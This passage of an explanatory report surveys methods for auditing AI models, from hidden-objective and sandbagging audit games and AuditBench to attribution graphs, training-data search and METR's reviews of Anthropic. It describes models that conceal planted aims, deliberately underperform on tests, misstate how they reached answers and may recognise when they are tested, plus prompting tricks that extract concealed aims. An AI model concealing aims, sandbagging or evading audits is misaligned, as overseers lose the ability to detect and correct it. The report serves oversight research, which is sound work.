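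Four teams who knew nothing about this training then had three days to investigate the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model queries, did not find it.

The winning teams relied on the training data, but they needed a clue about what to search for. Auditors found one clue with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's intermediate values into features that people can label. Features connected with the biases of reward models led them to the fake documents. Auditors also talked to the model, where they noticed odd habits in its answers or used prompts designed to get round its training against disclosure, and then looked in the data for an explanation.

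Afterwards the researchers tested eight techniques, already knowing the answer. One needs neither the weights nor the training data. A chatbot's training text contains markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, and the researchers had the model continue from a marker that opens the user's turn. The model had learned to conceal its aim when writing as the assistant, but this training had less effect when it wrote as the user. Public chat services don't normally let people prompt a model this way, so two auditors who both have "query access" may find out different things.

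The experiment suggests that access to weights and training data helps an auditor a lot, but one failed team is weak evidence. If access had made no difference and exactly one of the four teams had been bound to fail, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that it was the team that could only query the model.

The audit was also easier than a real one. The researchers had created the aim by training the model on documents that described it, so the training data contained the explanation in plain English. If a model picked up the same aim by accident, from thousands of slightly misjudged ratings, its training data would contain no such documents. People playing an auditing game also have good reason to suspect there is something to find.

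### Later audits

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 a team that included Marks and Treutlein gave the same model to an investigating program built on a language model. The program found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another program combined the findings of many separate investigations.

Human auditors did badly in a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that do worse on a test than they could, which might hide a dangerous ability from their testers. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and another team of three or four people had to identify those two. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic, the research group FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

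The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from coin tosses. They caught one of the two underperformers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

One of the auditors' internal tools was a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's intermediate values to detect deception. It correctly flagged one underperforming model, but it also raised false alarms, and they had trouble deciding when to trust it.

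The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on some correct answers to the test questions and watched for a sudden improvement. This exposed the underperformer they had missed, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly.

The training was more useful for correcting underperformance. One correct example was enough to restore both underperforming models to full performance. A developer could train every model this way before testing it, without knowing which ones needed it. Outside testers could do the same only if the developer let them train the model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that had started to underperform on its own might be harder to correct than one that researchers had trained to underperform.

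Both games involved few models and few auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, with 56 models made from Llama 3.3. Each model had one of 14 hidden habits and had been further trained not to reveal it. One gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. Another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. An investigating program built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was correct.

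| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Queries | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many passages for the model to continue | Queries | 58.0% |
| A helper that got the model to write users' messages | Queries | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the first words of the model's answers | Queries | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
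| A tool that pushed the model's internal values towards honesty | Internal | 22.3% |

The helper, another language model, made a large difference. Without it, the investigator could still have the model continue a passage, but never did so in two-thirds of its attempts and did no better than with chat alone. The honesty tool did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

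Other internal tools did better than this, but only on some models. The researchers had planted each habit in some models with documents, as Marks and colleagues did, and in others with example conversations. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against disclosure, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on average. On models with stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. When models with this stronger training had learned from conversations, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

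Casper and colleagues had argued that auditors need more than queries, but these results seem to count against that claim. For example, ordinary chat exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, but two of the query tools with helpers raised it to 15.

However, the comparison left out training data, which all three successful teams in the first audit had relied on. The results also depended on how well the investigator used each tool. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming. This was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable program might have followed up on the hint. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such differences to narrow as investigators improve.

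In a real audit, people would want to use all the available methods together. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) divides these methods into analyzing the training data, questioning the model and inspecting its internals, and finds that combining them is still a largely unsolved problem.

### Tracing one answer through a model

Researchers who study a model's internals also want to explain particular answers, which would help someone refused a loan more than a search for hidden aims would. As a model processes text, each of its dozens of layers produces thousands of numbers, and researchers start with these intermediate values. A single number seldom has a clear meaning by itself, because it may be high for both French poetry and computer code.

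To get round this, researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

For a particular answer, researchers record which features were active and calculate how much each contributed to later features and to the next word. They remove the weak connections, group similar features and draw the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph.

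*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) applied a version of this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that "Dallas" had activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" the most likely next word.

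As an invented example, suppose the Texas feature has a strength of 2 and each unit adds 1.5 to the model's preference for "Austin". The feature for naming a capital has a strength of 4, and each unit adds 0.5. The Texas feature then contributes 3 (2 × 1.5) and the other contributes 2 (4 × 0.5), so most of the preference for "Austin" comes from the Texas feature.

The diagram could be wrong, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features with the corresponding ones for California while the model ran. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result is much better evidence than the diagram alone, and getting it requires internal access.

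Tracing can also show that a model's explanation of how it got an answer is false. When the researchers had the model add 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned how people explain addition from its training text, and had separately learned a way to add.

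The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even those accounts are incomplete. When the researchers replaced parts of the model with the second network, which was meant to imitate them, the next word matched the original model's only about half the time. It also took someone a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan application with three months of bank statements would be far longer.

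Other researchers have been less successful with these tools. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported trying to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes detected it better, including in unfamiliar kinds of request, and the team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders. A year later, Sheshadri and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model, despite the success with AI regulation.

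A newer tool called an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in English about another model's intermediate values. In the same comparison, it was one of the two best internal tools but did worse than the best query tools. Its answers are easier to read than a list of features, but the oracle is itself a model and can be wrong.

Cryptographers have proved that even someone with complete access to a model can't always discover everything it will do, so better tools can't remove every doubt.

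### Searching the training data

Marks and colleagues' teams could search the training data because Anthropic gave it to them. Companies seldom let outsiders search theirs. The best-known search by outsiders was possible because LAION, a German nonprofit, had made its dataset public. LAION-5B, released in 2022, contains 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. It was made for training image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures, and the makers of Stable Diffusion trained their model on part of it.

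In 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine searched the collection for her own face and found photographs that her doctor had taken for her medical file. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for images of child sexual abuse, using the digital fingerprints of known illegal images and the dataset's own ratings of unsafe content. It found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset down, and in August 2024 released a new version with 2,236 links removed.

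In 2024, Human Rights Watch looked at fewer than 6,000 images, less than 0.0001 per cent of the collection, and found links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children. Some captions or web addresses included a child's name.

None of these searchers needed the code or weights of any model. They could also get links deleted or ask websites to take the pictures down. But deleting a link doesn't change a model already trained on the picture. Finding a photograph in the data also doesn't prove that a model can reproduce it.

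OLMoTrace connects training data with a model's output more directly. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released it in April 2025 for its OLMo language models, whose training data it publishes in full. For an answer from one of these models, OLMoTrace highlights passages that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them.

The training data contains about 4.6 trillion word fragments, too many to read through for every search, so the institute's programmers built an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. The program keeps the longest and most unusual matches and displays them within seconds.

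Suppose an OLMo model gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. If OLMoTrace finds the same sentence in a travel blog in the training data, the user has a likely source for the mistake and can check it against a better one. The tool's developers acknowledge that the match doesn't prove the blog caused the mistake. The model might have given the same year without training on the blog. Finding no match proves even less, because the model could have learned the year from a document that worded it differently.

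Relying on exact matches would be a serious weakness in an audit for hidden aims. If a model keeps adding chocolate to recipes, searching its training data for text that matches those recipes would probably turn up cookery websites. The fake documents that explained the behaviour were about reward models and may not have shared any phrases with the recipes.

European law requires much less disclosure than there was in either of these examples. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. For models released before then, companies have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, a company must name the main public datasets it used, describe its other sources, and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped,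 ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.

The template lets a company report the amount of text by ticking a box. One box covers everything from 1 billion to 10 trillion word fragments, so two companies could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

A newspaper could learn from such a summary that a company had scraped its website, and could ask for payment or go to court. Lapine couldn't have learned from one that her medical photographs were in the data. If a company listed LAION-5B as a source, outsiders could search that dataset themselves, but not data the company had licensed privately or generated. The fake documents in the hidden-objectives experiment would have counted as synthetic data, and a general description of them might not have mentioned reward models.

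### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies can also show a reviewer confidential evidence and let the reviewer publish a judgement. METR, a nonprofit, has done several such reviews. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer.

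In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and had counted missing answers as "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

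Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and METR received a confidential version. In the section on misalignment (aims or behaviour that the developer didn't intend), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive faults it didn't know about. It also listed several reasons this argument might be wrong, including that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

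In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the confidential report. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

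The confidential version of the report contained examples, missing from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but removed nothing.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR much closer access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. It could still redact confidential information.

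METR used its new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for outside oversight because a model can help build its successor inside the company before outsiders have examined either. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

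METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

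The confidential version of the August report also differed from the public one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

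The difference affected METR's judgement of the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

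METR published a table listing the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The table is more informative than a blacked-out page because readers can tell which conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they still can't check those conclusions. Rudin and colleagues could find ProPublica's mistake about age and COMPAS scores because ProPublica had published its data. If METR had misread one of Anthropic's internal charts, nobody outside the two organisations could tell.

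The public also has to trust METR's independence. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, and METR could not make Anthropic continue.

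The November assessment also didn't test the newest models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. In the terms Casper and colleagues use, METR had excellent outside-the-box access, which suited a question about the pace of research. That access wouldn't have been enough to look for a hidden aim like the one Marks and colleagues planted.

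### What the European Commission can demand

Unlike METR, the European Commission doesn't need a company's permission to evaluate its models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, and if these don't establish whether the company is following the rules, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU.

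The Act lets the Commission ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Experts could use a programming interface to send a model thousands of queries. To use the methods that succeeded in the first hidden-objectives audit, they would need the weights and the training data, which the source code wouldn't include. This passage mentions neither, though "technical means" could reasonably be read to cover the weights. The Commission can ask about the data when it demands documents.

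If a company refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic could drop METR's check of its computing power without penalty, but a company that dropped such a check during a Commission evaluation would risk a fine.

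The Commission's officials and experts must protect trade secrets and source code, so the public may learn as little about their evidence as it did about METR's. They will also have to use the same auditing methods as everyone else. If they prompt a model and search its internals without finding any faults, they won't be able to tell from that alone whether the model has no faults or the methods missed them.
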